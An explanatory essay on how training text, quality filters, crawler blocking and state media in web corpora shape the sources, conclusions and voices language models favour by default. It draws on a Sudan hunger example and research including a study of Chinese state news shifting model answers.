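# How training text shapes which sources, conclusions and voices an AI model favours by default

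## What a default judgement is and how training could produce one

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text called the training corpus, to predict what text comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. Some people, countries and institutions wrote far more of the corpus than others did, and users often ask about matters on which those writers disagree. A default judgement is what a model believes, concludes or brings forward when nothing in the request tells it how to choose. ("Believes" is shorthand here: the model treats a claim as true when it answers.)

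Take a user who asks an assistant what is causing the food crisis in Sudan, and adds nothing else.

The assistant first has to decide which reports to believe. In May 2026 three United Nations agencies warned in the World Food Programme's *Risk of Famine persists* (2026) that nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in every five, faced crisis levels of hunger. The figure came from the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), which aid agencies use to grade hunger. In October the IPC warned of a growing risk of famine in Darfur and Kordofan. Two weeks later Sudan's foreign ministry called the food situation reassuring and denied claims of famine, as the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk reported in *خارجية السودان* (2026). There can be a risk of famine without a famine, but it is harder to reconcile the word "reassuring" with 19.5 million people facing crisis levels of hunger.

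Sources also differ in how they explain the hunger in Sudan. The World Health Organization's release on the October alert, which appeared as allAfrica's *IPC Sudan Food Insecurity and Malnutrition Alert* (2026), lists conflict, mass displacement, severe drought and inadequate humanitarian funding. The International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid group, included drought in its headline, *War and El Niño-driven drought deplete food stocks*. The Somoud Alliance, a Sudanese civilian coalition, blames the war, restrictions on aid and the destruction of livelihoods, and rejects natural causes, according to allAfrica's *Famine in Sudan Is a Product of War, Not a Natural Disaster* (2026). An answer that opens with "conflict and climate" and one that opens with "armed groups are blocking food" could rest on much the same facts, but they would give a reader different ideas of who should do what.

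The last choice is whom the answer quotes. allAfrica's *Famine Risk Is Rising in Sudan As 19.5 Million Face Acute Hunger* (2026) leads with a joint statement by Britain and 31 partners. It also reports the views of Sudan's Emergency Lawyers group and of a displaced people's coordination body, which wants a 90-day truce. Mahdi Dawood al-Khalifa's Arabic article *إنكار المجاعة لن يُطعم الجائعين* ("Denying the famine will not feed the hungry", 2026), published in a Sudanese online paper, rebuts the ministry. An English answer could include only the ministers and the UN without saying anything false.

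*Insidious by Design* (2026) gives a real example of a default conclusion. Its researchers asked four models what separates "developed" countries from "underdeveloped" ones. Every model answered with the usual measures, such as GDP, life expectancy and literacy, and briefly acknowledged criticism of them. None mentioned the theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, which the historian Walter Rodney set out in 1972.

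### From corpus to answer

Several steps lie between the corpus and the answer about Sudan, and a default can enter at any of them.

Developers make judgements about what good text looks like before training begins, when they select the documents a model will learn from. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) describes how they filter collections such as Common Crawl, a public archive that then held around 250 billion web pages. One rule gives each document a score, and another decides which scores qualify for inclusion. The score can be as simple as the document's length, or it can be the estimated likelihood that the document is a Wikipedia article.

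Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a confident wrong guess gets a large penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so the model is trained to predict a conspiracy forum in the same way as a medical journal.

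Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers supply example dialogues and adjust the model so that its replies match what they, or the raters they hire, prefer. Those raters bring their own standpoint, as Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, and a project manager or client often decides which values the ratings should reward. Researchers disagree about how much of pretraining survives this stage. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, argue that the model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds that if post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many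 speakers, its values come from whatever those fragments contain. Its habits of trust would presumably come from them too.

The system prompt is text that the company running a product places before every user's question. It might tell the model to cite official bodies or to stay neutral on politics. Users rarely see it. Different system prompts can lead two products that run on the same model to answer the Sudan question differently.

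Retrieval means fetching documents, often by web search, and giving them to the model before it answers. Developers add it because models that rely on memory often make things up, as Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) explain in *Whose Facts Win?*. Retrieval also lets a model use an alert published after its training ended. But it gives the model documents that contradict one another, because some are out of date, some concern a different thing with the same name and some are false. Unless the prompt settles whether to believe the IPC or the ministry, the model has to choose.

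In some products, the last step is verification, which checks the individual claims in a draft answer against documents or a second model. This check can depend on the same judgement it is meant to correct. For example, one prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting evidence, instructs a model to revise an answer and to "consider the quality, recency, and credibility of different sources". The quoted instruction leaves the model to decide which sources are credible.

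### Why predicting text could teach a model whom to trust

Even if pretraining does not reward truth, a model could still learn to rely on some sources more than others. The usual explanation is that identifying the source of a text helps the model predict what comes next.

A toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates the idea. It uses an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe a different set, and some believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article is unsigned and has a single author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small recurrent network on them (an older and much simpler design than today's assistants use). The articles it then produced were mostly coherent, with 31% fitting the first kind of author, 33% the second, and the remaining 36% only the third.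 A simple classifier could identify the author type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth proposition. The network was never told that there were authors, but it learned to distinguish the types because an author's past statements help to predict the next one. The network as a whole held no consistent view of the encyclopedia's world, which is a reason for caution when asking what a model "really" believes.

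Knowing the author's beliefs is not yet knowing whether the author is right. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, add that step. Suppose every document makes two claims. In a share ρ of documents both are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that ignores the difference must hedge on the second claim and can give the correct answer a probability of only about ρ. A model that compares the first claim with what it has memorised can tell which kind of document it is in. When there are very many possible wrong answers, this knowledge lowers the average penalty on the second claim by

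H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

That is one bit when half the documents are reliable and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The team trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind current models, on such data. The models first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true contexts from false ones.

The argument depends on falsehoods clustering in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues found that in labelled news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both "certainly false" about twice as often as expected by chance (0.09% of pairs against 0.044%). This is weak evidence because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate sentence about a strike that never took place can count as false.

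Some evidence comes from Alpaca, a small instruction-following model from 2023. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest that models group truthful writers together by features they share, such as a formal style. They tested Alpaca on questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Further training on true answers raised its share of truthful replies from 39% to 74% on questions about unrelated facts, and training on false answers cut it to 10%. The training facts were no help with the test facts, so the training had changed something more general. That may have been something simpler than a notion of truth, such as a tendency to answer "no", which the team concede is often right because many of the questions contain a false premise.

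A model might also learn more from some sources than from others while it is still being trained. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Wikipedia and the message board 4chan as contrasting examples.

### Frequency, agreement and prestige as stand-ins

During pretraining, a model has only text, so it can't check a claim about Darfur by going there. Anything it learns about reliability comes from signs in the text, which may not match how reliable a claim or source actually is.

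Frequency is the simplest way training could produce a default judgement. According to the survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023), how well a model learns a fact depends heavily on how often the fact appears in the corpus. In Ravfogel and colleagues' toy world, the "true" answer is the frequent one. A claim that a thousand English news sites copied from one wire story has an advantage over a claim that appeared once in Arabic.

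Agreement between sources is a better sign, and people use it too. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, on conflicting biographies of invented people, attributed to invented newspapers. When one group of newspapers matched most of the other text about some of these people, the model came to favour that group's accounts of other people too, where it had no other basis for choosing.

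This works well enough when errors are scattered, but badly when they agree with one another. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once solved correctly and once wrongly. When the errors were random, his 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59% of the probability, where copying the training frequencies would give 50%. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct share was 48.8%, or no preference. One false rule of a different construction did get less probability than the correct one, so consistency is not the only factor. Politics is very different from arithmetic, but a government that repeats the same falsehood through many outlets also produces consistent errors.

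Sources can also seem to agree independently when they are repeating the same findings. The releases on hunger in Sudan from WFP, the WHO and the International Rescue Committee all pass on IPC findings, so someone who knows how the aid system works would count them as roughly one source.

A source's prestige shows in its writing style. Li and colleagues also tested whether models favour some styles over others, using randomly invented facts so that style carried no information about which claim was right. LLaMA-2-7B favoured the newspaper-style version over the social-media version in 60.7% of tests, and correct spelling over bad spelling in 59.5%. Three other small models, two of them Chinese, showed similar preferences. These preferences were modest, and the one for newspaper style reversed when the team trained the model on data in which that style usually accompanied the minority claim.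 Because the experiments used further training of finished models, they only suggest how pretraining might have created the preference.

Joshi and colleagues found, in a synthetic arithmetic setting, that a model's truthfulness was harder to read from its internal state when the accurate speakers had nothing in common. A Sudanese displaced people's committee that posts accurate news in colloquial Arabic shares few surface features with the BBC. If models recognise reliable writers by such shared features, they will trust the committee less than its accuracy warrants. None of these experiments tested that case.

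### Errors, stereotypes, refusals and two senses of bias

A default judgement is easy to confuse with a factual error, a stereotype or a refusal. An assistant that puts Darfur in eastern Sudan has made a factual error. A default judgement may involve no error, as when every cause in the answer is real and the issue is their order, though a bad default about sources will certainly produce errors. A stereotype applies a generalisation about a group to its members, for instance by assuming that a government must be stealing the grain because African governments are corrupt. Stereotypes can contribute to a default judgement, but a model can prefer UN reports to ministry reports without assuming anything about Sudanese people. An assistant that refuses to discuss the war has not picked any explanation, so its refusal is not a default judgement either.

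A user can test whether an answer reflects a default by changing the request. If the user asks for the views of Sudanese civil society and the answer changes accordingly, the earlier answer reflected a default. If it does not change, the model may lack the information, or its preference may be too strong for the request to override.

Researchers use "bias" in two senses. In the statistical sense, a bias is a systematic departure from some reference point, such as an even split between two sources. In the normative sense, it is an unjustified departure. A model that sides with the IPC over the foreign ministry nineteen times in twenty has a large statistical bias, but whether it has a normative one depends on which source deserves belief. IPC's *New evidence reveals rapidly worsening conditions across Greater Darfur and Kordofan* (2026) describes nutrition surveys since January 2026 that found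 critical levels of acute malnutrition across much of Darfur. The ministry speaks for one side in a war. The skew therefore looks justified here, and an assistant that favoured both equally would be worse.

The same skew may be wrong for a different claim. A body that measures malnutrition well has no special authority on who closed a particular road, but the people stuck behind the roadblock might. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) makes a related point about single, all-purpose ratings of a source. It also takes up a distinction from earlier work between misjudging how reliable a source is and judging it correctly but failing to use the judgement, two errors that need different remedies. For quotation, even the right reference point is unclear, since groups could be weighted by their size, their expertise or how much they stand to lose. Critics who speak of epistemic injustice, the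 philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people as knowers, are therefore making a normative claim that a measured skew alone cannot establish.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Researchers have studied the question in several ways. Some count who wrote the training text and what the filters removed, which shows an imbalance in the input but not whether it affects the output. Others run training experiments, in which they change the text and measure how the model changes. These experiments provide the best evidence of cause, but nearly all of them use models far smaller than the assistants of late 2026.

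In controlled tests, researchers hold a claim fixed and vary only the name attached to it. Schuster and colleagues used invented newspapers, agencies and people, so that no real outlet's reputation could interfere. Such tests isolate a source preference cleanly but cannot show whether it came from pretraining or post-training. In survey comparisons, researchers give a model opinion-poll questions and check which population's answers its own most resemble, but a resemblance can arise in many ways. In audits, researchers ask ordinary questions, often of finished products, and record which people, places and websites turn up. Audits come closest to what the user asking about Sudan would see, and for the same reason they mix the effects of training, system prompt and search engine.

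## Who wrote the training text and what the filters kept

The companies behind the leading assistants do not publish the text they train on, so outsiders cannot count who wrote it. Researchers study open collections instead. Two of the largest are FineWeb, which holds English pages, and FineWeb-2, which holds pages in other languages. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, built both from Common Crawl by extracting the text, filtering it and removing duplicates. AI companies also use Common Crawl, but they add licensed and private text and apply their own filters, so FineWeb is only a rough guide to what a commercial model learned from.

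### Languages and regions

Most of this text is English. Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, labelled all 30.9 billion pages of the two collections, and their totals imply that at least 83% are in English. That overstates the amount of distinct English text, because FineWeb keeps another copy of a page each time a new crawl picks it up. When Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, counted each address only once, 79 million English news pages shrank to 21 million, while 39 million in other languages shrank only to 37 million. If the rest of the web repeats at similar rates, English makes up closer to 60% of the distinct pages, though a model trained on the whole collection would still train on the repeats.

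The other languages have about five billion pages between them, and six (Russian, Chinese, German, Spanish, Japanese and French) account for about 60% of those. Below those six, a language's page count has little to do with how many people speak it. Standard Arabic has 62 million pages, fewer than half as many as Dutch. Icelandic has 3.0 million and Swahili 1.2 million. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) reports that Portuguese, which it ranks as the fifth most spoken language in the world, makes up about 2% of the pages in a typical Common Crawl crawl.

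Language doesn't settle where a page comes from, since an English page could be from Lagos or Leeds. To estimate this, Al Ghussin and colleagues wrote a program that looks at the page's address, never at its text, and stops at the first clue it finds:

1. an explicit country setting in the address, such as "country=ca";
2. a match in a table of 1.3 million known sites and sections of sites, which the team had built beforehand by weighing several clues (the address, the language the page declares, the language a detector finds) across many crawls;
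3. a country marker in a telling position, such as a first folder named "jp";
4. a national ending such as .fr or .de, leaving out endings like .tv and .ai that sites all over the world use.

If all four fail, the page gets no region, which happened to 74% of pages. The labels that do exist are rough. In a sample of the most confident ones, the region matched the one the page declared in 41% of cases and the country of the server in 22%. The team warn against treating the label as the author's location. A Sudanese newspaper run from Cairo under a .com address could easily end up with no region or the wrong one.

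Still, the differences are too large for labelling errors to explain easily. Al Ghussin and colleagues report a gap between regions of more than a hundredfold. British English is the largest single combination of language and region, with 1.33 billion pages. Oceania has 719 million English pages. Middle Africa, which has several times as many people, has 20.5 million, plus 1.6 million in the region's own main languages. French is the most common official language there, so the high proportion of English is surprising and suggests that many of the English pages come from sites with little connection to the region. At the bottom of the scale, the team found 546 pages in Chichewa from Malawi.

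Where there are few pages, the number of writers can be even smaller. In about a third of the language and region pairs that the team examined closely, more than half the pages came from a single site. In 83 pairs, every page came from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm that publishes machine translations.

Some of this imbalance may arise before filtering, when the crawler selects which sites to visit. Common Crawl relies mainly on harmonic centrality, which is high for a site that many other sites can reach through few links. A site that few others link to therefore starts at a disadvantage, however accurate it is. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026), a study from the foundation that runs Common Crawl, simulated a crawler that could fetch only a limited share of the pages. Visiting the most central sites first roughly halved the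 number of top-level domains (endings such as .com or .sd) compared with visiting sites at random.

### How a quality filter scores a page

Developers discard most crawled pages as low quality before training a model. The best-documented test of whose writing survives is *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), in which Gururangan, Card and colleagues used OpenAI's description to rebuild the filter for GPT-3, its 2020 model.

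First, the developer picks examples of good text. Here they were Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in popular posts. A random sample of Common Crawl serves as the contrast. Next, a program turns every text into counts of its words and short word sequences. It then learns a weight for each one, positive if it is commoner in the good examples and negative if it is commoner in the random sample. To score a new page, the program multiplies each count x by its weight w, adds up the results and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

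z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 2 gives 0.88 and a total of −2 gives 0.12. The developer then keeps pages that score above a cut-off, or keeps each page with a probability that rises with its score. The rebuilt filter classified the two kinds of text with 92% accuracy.

The score measures how closely a page resembles the chosen examples, and no step in the procedure checks whether the page is true or well argued. The examples came from a narrow group. In an open copy of the Reddit-linked collection, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian were the two largest sources.

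Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing the filter preferred on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools, which gave them one kind of text from very different places. They matched the schools to census data and found that articles from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, scored higher on average. Each effect was modest with the others held constant. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were double, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. The combined effect is larger. Based on the team's coefficients, a school in a fully urban county, in an area where 65% of adults have degrees, would score about 10 points higher than one in a fully rural county, in an area where 15% do.

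All the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Much of the rest was probably due to subject matter. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food, and an article containing "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than one without. The comparison between schools did not control for topic, and students in rich suburbs may simply write more about national politics. That would change the explanation, but the filter would still be more likely to keep their articles.

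The same team scored about 17,000 articles from news outlets that a rating service considered either highly factual or unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. An unreliable site that writes like a newspaper would pass the filter about as easily as a reliable one. A first-person account from a displaced people's camp would score lower because it is in the first person, if the pattern for pronouns holds outside American schools.

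Developers have since moved to other filters. Ostendorff lists the main ones behind open corpora:

- DCLM, a fast word-based classifier
- FineWeb-Edu, a slower neural network that looks for educational value
- Nemotron-CC, which combines three classifiers and sorts pages into five tiers
- GneissWeb, which uses five classifiers specialised by topic

The filters all learn from examples that someone chose. Differences between sites account for 43% to 62% of the variation in their scores, and differences between pages of the same site account for the rest, so filtering pages is largely a way of choosing sites.

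Ostendorff also compared how these filters treat languages, a difference that Lucy and colleagues had pointed out in 2024. The filters trained on English disagree widely. DCLM gave the typical non-English site a score of 0.29 and the typical English one 0.0005, while one Nemotron-CC classifier favoured English, scoring the typical non-English site 0.37 and the typical English one 0.49. A developer who sorts pages by language before filtering would avoid the worst of this. The comparison doesn't repeat the school newspaper test, and it doesn't show whether the newer filters also favour wealthier writers within English.

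### State media in the crawls

If filters can't tell reliable news from unreliable news, it matters what news they are applied to. Li, Haider and colleagues studied state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. This category is broader than state-coordinated media, which is text that a government has itself scripted or selected for distribution. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, a database that grades how far governments control each one, and extracted every page from those outlets' sites in FineWeb and FineWeb-2. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, holds 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. For most of their analysis, they merged the grades into two groups, "controlled" and "independent". The BBC counts as independent, while Xinhua, RT and Al Jazeera count as controlled. These labels are based on who has power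 over the newsroom, not on whether a given article is accurate.

Among state media pages in the English crawls, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, mainly because independent public broadcasters almost disappeared from the crawls. State media as a whole was always a small part of the corpus, making up 0.36% of English pages in 2013, about 0.6% at its peak in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the two sets of figures shows that controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages in 2013 to 0.18% in 2025, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%.

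In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled, while the number of independent pages held steady. From 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold and the number of controlled pages changed far less, which Li, Haider and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers.

The 93% figure also depends on the team's decision to apply State Media Monitor's 2025 grades to every year. In 2025, the monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. This change matters a good deal because the United States has more English pages in the dataset than any other country. With the 2022 grades, the rise is still steep, from 33% to 82%.

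State media weighs far more in languages with little other text:

| Language | Pages in FineWeb-2 | Share from state media | Controlled share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 166,000 | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 238,000 | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 2.1 million | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 1.2 million | 7.7% | 0% |
| Hausa | 570,000 | 7.0% | 2.7% |
| Khmer | 1.6 million | 6.8% | 85.1% |
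| Arabic | 62 million | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 699 million | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 636 million | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Uyghur figure of 17.8% is the most striking, but it is a share of only 166,000 pages, so it represents about 30,000 pages from controlled state outlets. Beijing may not control all of these outlets, because Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds and which has long published in Uyghur, has had the same label since the 2025 change. Some of the remaining outlets have no grade. The Arabic row is more relevant to the user asking about Sudan. About one Arabic page in 23 comes from a controlled state outlet, compared with fewer than one in 500 English pages.

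Even a fifth of one per cent could matter, because news is only a small part of the web, and on a narrow subject a few thousand state articles might be most of the text available. A model could also carry over what it learned in English when it answers in Uyghur. Only a training experiment can settle how much such pages matter, and other researchers have run one with Chinese state-coordinated media.

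### Publishers that block crawlers

Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away by publishing a file called robots.txt, which lists what each crawler should not fetch. Compliance is voluntary, but the major AI crawlers whose operators promise to respect the file generally do.

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared these files on 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified by Media Bias/Fact Check ratings. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0% blocked at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The relevant crawler for FineWeb is Common Crawl's CCBot. The share of reputable sites blocking it rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 48.3% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 1.0% to 3.1%. The timing fits the collapse of independent state media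 in the crawls and supports the explanation Li, Haider and colleagues gave for it.

Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, an article by the co-head of the American campaign group Free Press, reports that sites with very low factual ratings are about 90% open to AI crawlers and highly factual ones only 50%. The figures come from a study by the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group, announced in PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026). The firm checked 27 crawlers against 153 American news and political outlets. It also found that far-right sites were nearly 80% open and centre-left sites less than 40%. The results point in the same direction as those of the larger study by Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, but both studies used the same rating service, so they are not fully independent.

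The article is wrong to say that models "are disproportionately trained on" low-fact and right-leaning sources. Neither study looked inside a training corpus. Both measured which sites permit crawling, and several other factors affect what a model learns from. Quality filters remove many of the pages that crawlers collect. Publishers that block crawlers can sell their archives instead, and PSG Consulting itself counted about a dozen major public licensing deals covering more than 50 publications. Some sites also block crawlers at the server, whatever their robots.txt file contains. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. With an older Anthropic crawler's name, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The two groups do differ in their stated rules, but the difference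 is much less consistent in the requests they actually refuse.

Old crawls also remain available. FineWeb goes back to 2013, so a model trained on all of it still gets a decade of BBC reporting from before the blocks. The missing material is recent coverage, such as later reporting on the war in Sudan, which began in April 2023, a few months before reputable publishers started blocking AI crawlers in large numbers.

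## Experiments that link training text to a model's trust and opinions

Training experiments can test whether these imbalances change a model. Training a large model from scratch for every change to the text would cost too much, so researchers mostly use small models or train a finished model a little further, which is called fine-tuning.

### Teaching a model which source to believe

Krasheninnikov and colleagues used Pythia-2.8B, an open model from 2023, to test their idea that a model learns more from reliable sources. Their "sources" were tags made of six random characters, so the model could have no prior opinion of them.

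The material covered 4,000 famous people, with six questions and answers about each. The team replaced the names with invented aliases, so a question might read "What did xyz do?" and its answer "Queen". Separate training texts, called definitions, revealed who an alias was. Each gave a tag, the alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The experiment then had three steps:

1. The model trained on questions, answers and definitions together. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers. Definitions with another tag never did: one might present abc as Socrates while the answers had abc living in the UK.
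2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, and no questions or answers. All of these definitions were correct, and nothing in this round rewarded the model for treating the tags differently.
3. The team asked questions about the new aliases.

The model answered questions more accurately about aliases that the reliable tag had introduced. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how far it treated them as true. The team call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text without anyone designing it to. The gap was small but appeared consistently across 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. It also appeared when the definitions after the tag were worded more naturally, as in "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra".

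The effect first became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it grew with size. Part of that growth may only reflect that bigger models have learned more about Socrates, since a model that has not learned where he lived cannot detect that a definition is wrong. The team also found the effect in GPT-Neo, Llama 2 7B and T5-3B, but all of these models date from 2023 or earlier.

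In a further test, the tags were not always right. When a tag was right half the time, the model ignored it. When the good tag was right 95% of the time, the model absorbed its false definitions more than the bad tag's true ones, even though answers in the same training data contradicted the false ones. The source's record outweighed the evidence on the particular claim. By analogy, a model might also absorb the occasional false claim from an aid agency that is right 95% of the time.

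In the second round of training, the team included a third tag that the model had never seen. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better with this unknown tag than with the reliable one. This might partly make sense if the model had mainly learned to discount the unreliable source, but that doesn't explain why an unknown source would do better than one with a perfect record. The team could not explain it either. When they merged the two rounds of training into one, the reliable tag did better.

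They have a partial account of the mechanism. Every training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. After the first round, the push from a reliable-tag definition was more closely aligned with the push from the matching questions and answers, so learning the definition also improved the answers. The team also trained a simple classifier to identify which tag had introduced the alias, using the model's internal state as it processed a question. With definitions in the usual word order, the classifier did no better than chance. The tag therefore seems to have had its effect when the model learned the definition, rather than through the model recalling the source and weighing it when answering. If large models learn in the same way, an assistant could hold a belief because of where it read it and be unable to report that.

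These results come from artificial data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open whether the same thing happens with the text that real models learn from, where a web address at the start of each page could serve as the tag. They describe a related experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), who put one fixed string in front of "useful" training documents and found that the model then answered questions about those documents better. Usefulness there depended on how often documents about the subject appeared, not on whether they agreed with other text. A source label can therefore increase what a model learns from a document, but a label that tracks frequency would favour widely covered subjects over accurate reports.

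### From Chinese state news to an answer

The best-documented case of real text changing a model's conclusions concerns China. Waight, Yang and colleagues followed state-coordinated media from open corpora to commercial assistants in six studies, published in *Nature* in 2026 as *State media control influences large language models*. They started with two collections, one of 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and one of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

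For study 1, in March and April 2024, the team searched for this material in CulturaX, an open multilingual corpus that derives from Common Crawl. They counted every run of five words in each document and compared two documents by the cosine similarity of their counts a and b:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

If two documents are equally long and never repeat a run, this is the share of runs they have in common. The team counted 0.2 or more as a match, a threshold low enough to allow for the menus and advertisements around an article on a web page. By this measure, 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared wording with state-coordinated news. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

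Only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site. Most of the copying happened elsewhere on the Chinese web, which helps explain why counting only state outlets' own websites gives a much lower figure (0.2% of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2).

The team's summary for general readers, Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, states that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That ratio compares wording from state articles copied anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. A fairer but still large figure comes from matching Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state articles, which showed the state material to be 12 times more common.

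Study 2 tested whether commercial models had been trained on this material, since companies might have removed it beforehand. The team took the 1,000 20-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web text, gave the models the first ten words of each and compared the completions with the originals. A completion counted as memorised if its edit distance from the real ending (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, scaled for length) was below 0.4. In January 2025, five models, including GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. Their rates for common phrases from ordinary Chinese web text were no higher. The state phrases were also harder to predict by a standard statistical measure, so the models were probably not guessing clichés. This is good evidence that the models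 were trained on the phrases, but not that this training changed any opinion.

Study 3 is the training experiment. The team took Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023 that had seen very little Chinese, and gave separate copies further pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news, similar in topic, year and length
- a random sample of CulturaX without either kind of match

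The researchers saved a version of each copy after every 6,400 documents, up to 64,000, and gave every version the same post-training in English. They then asked each version 144 political questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to the Chinese government. If the documents had no effect, the new model's answer would be judged more favourable about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it was judged more favourable almost 80% of the time.

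All three sets made the model more favourable, so part of the change came from training on more Chinese text of any sort. Scripted news had a larger effect than unscripted news on similar events, which suggests that wording matters as well as subject. After 64,000 documents, the models gave different answers to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The original model and the one trained on the CulturaX sample answered yes, the one trained on unscripted news described a hybrid system, and the one trained on scripted news answered no and called China a democratic country.

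The change also carried over to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, the same order as their token overlap with simplified Chinese.

Waight and colleagues warn that their experiment only imitates commercial training. Models are more sensitive to the text they are trained on last, and here the scripted news came last. It was also undiluted, whereas in CulturaX about one Chinese document in 60 matches state-coordinated news, and commercial developers mix Chinese text with a much larger amount of other text. The experiment shows that such articles can move a model's conclusions, but it doesn't measure how far they moved ChatGPT's.

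### Signs of the same effect in commercial assistants

If Chinese training text shapes answers in Chinese more than answers in English, a commercial model should describe the Chinese government more favourably when a user writes in Chinese. Study 4 tested this prediction by putting the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages in November 2023. Nine research assistants later compared the answers after translation, without knowing which language each was originally in. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

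The team then ran a larger version with 828 questions about six countries, using language models to judge the answers. On questions about China, the answer in Chinese was judged friendlier in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was wider for the larger model in each family, so greater capability had not removed it. Answers about Russia and North Korea were also friendlier in Chinese for several of the models, while those about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus judged their own answers as well as those of the smaller models. The team checked the judges against a sample of human labels and found that correcting for the judges' errors changed the results little.

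Researchers' questions can be very different from what users type, so Study 5 used 822 real Chinese prompts to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, and 130 questions from the Chinese question-and-answer sites Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu. Every model again answered more favourably in Chinese. In the study's sample of ChatGPT requests about Chinese politics, half were for text, such as a school essay or something for work, and only 30% were for information or opinions. A favourable default may therefore reach more readers through essays than through direct answers.

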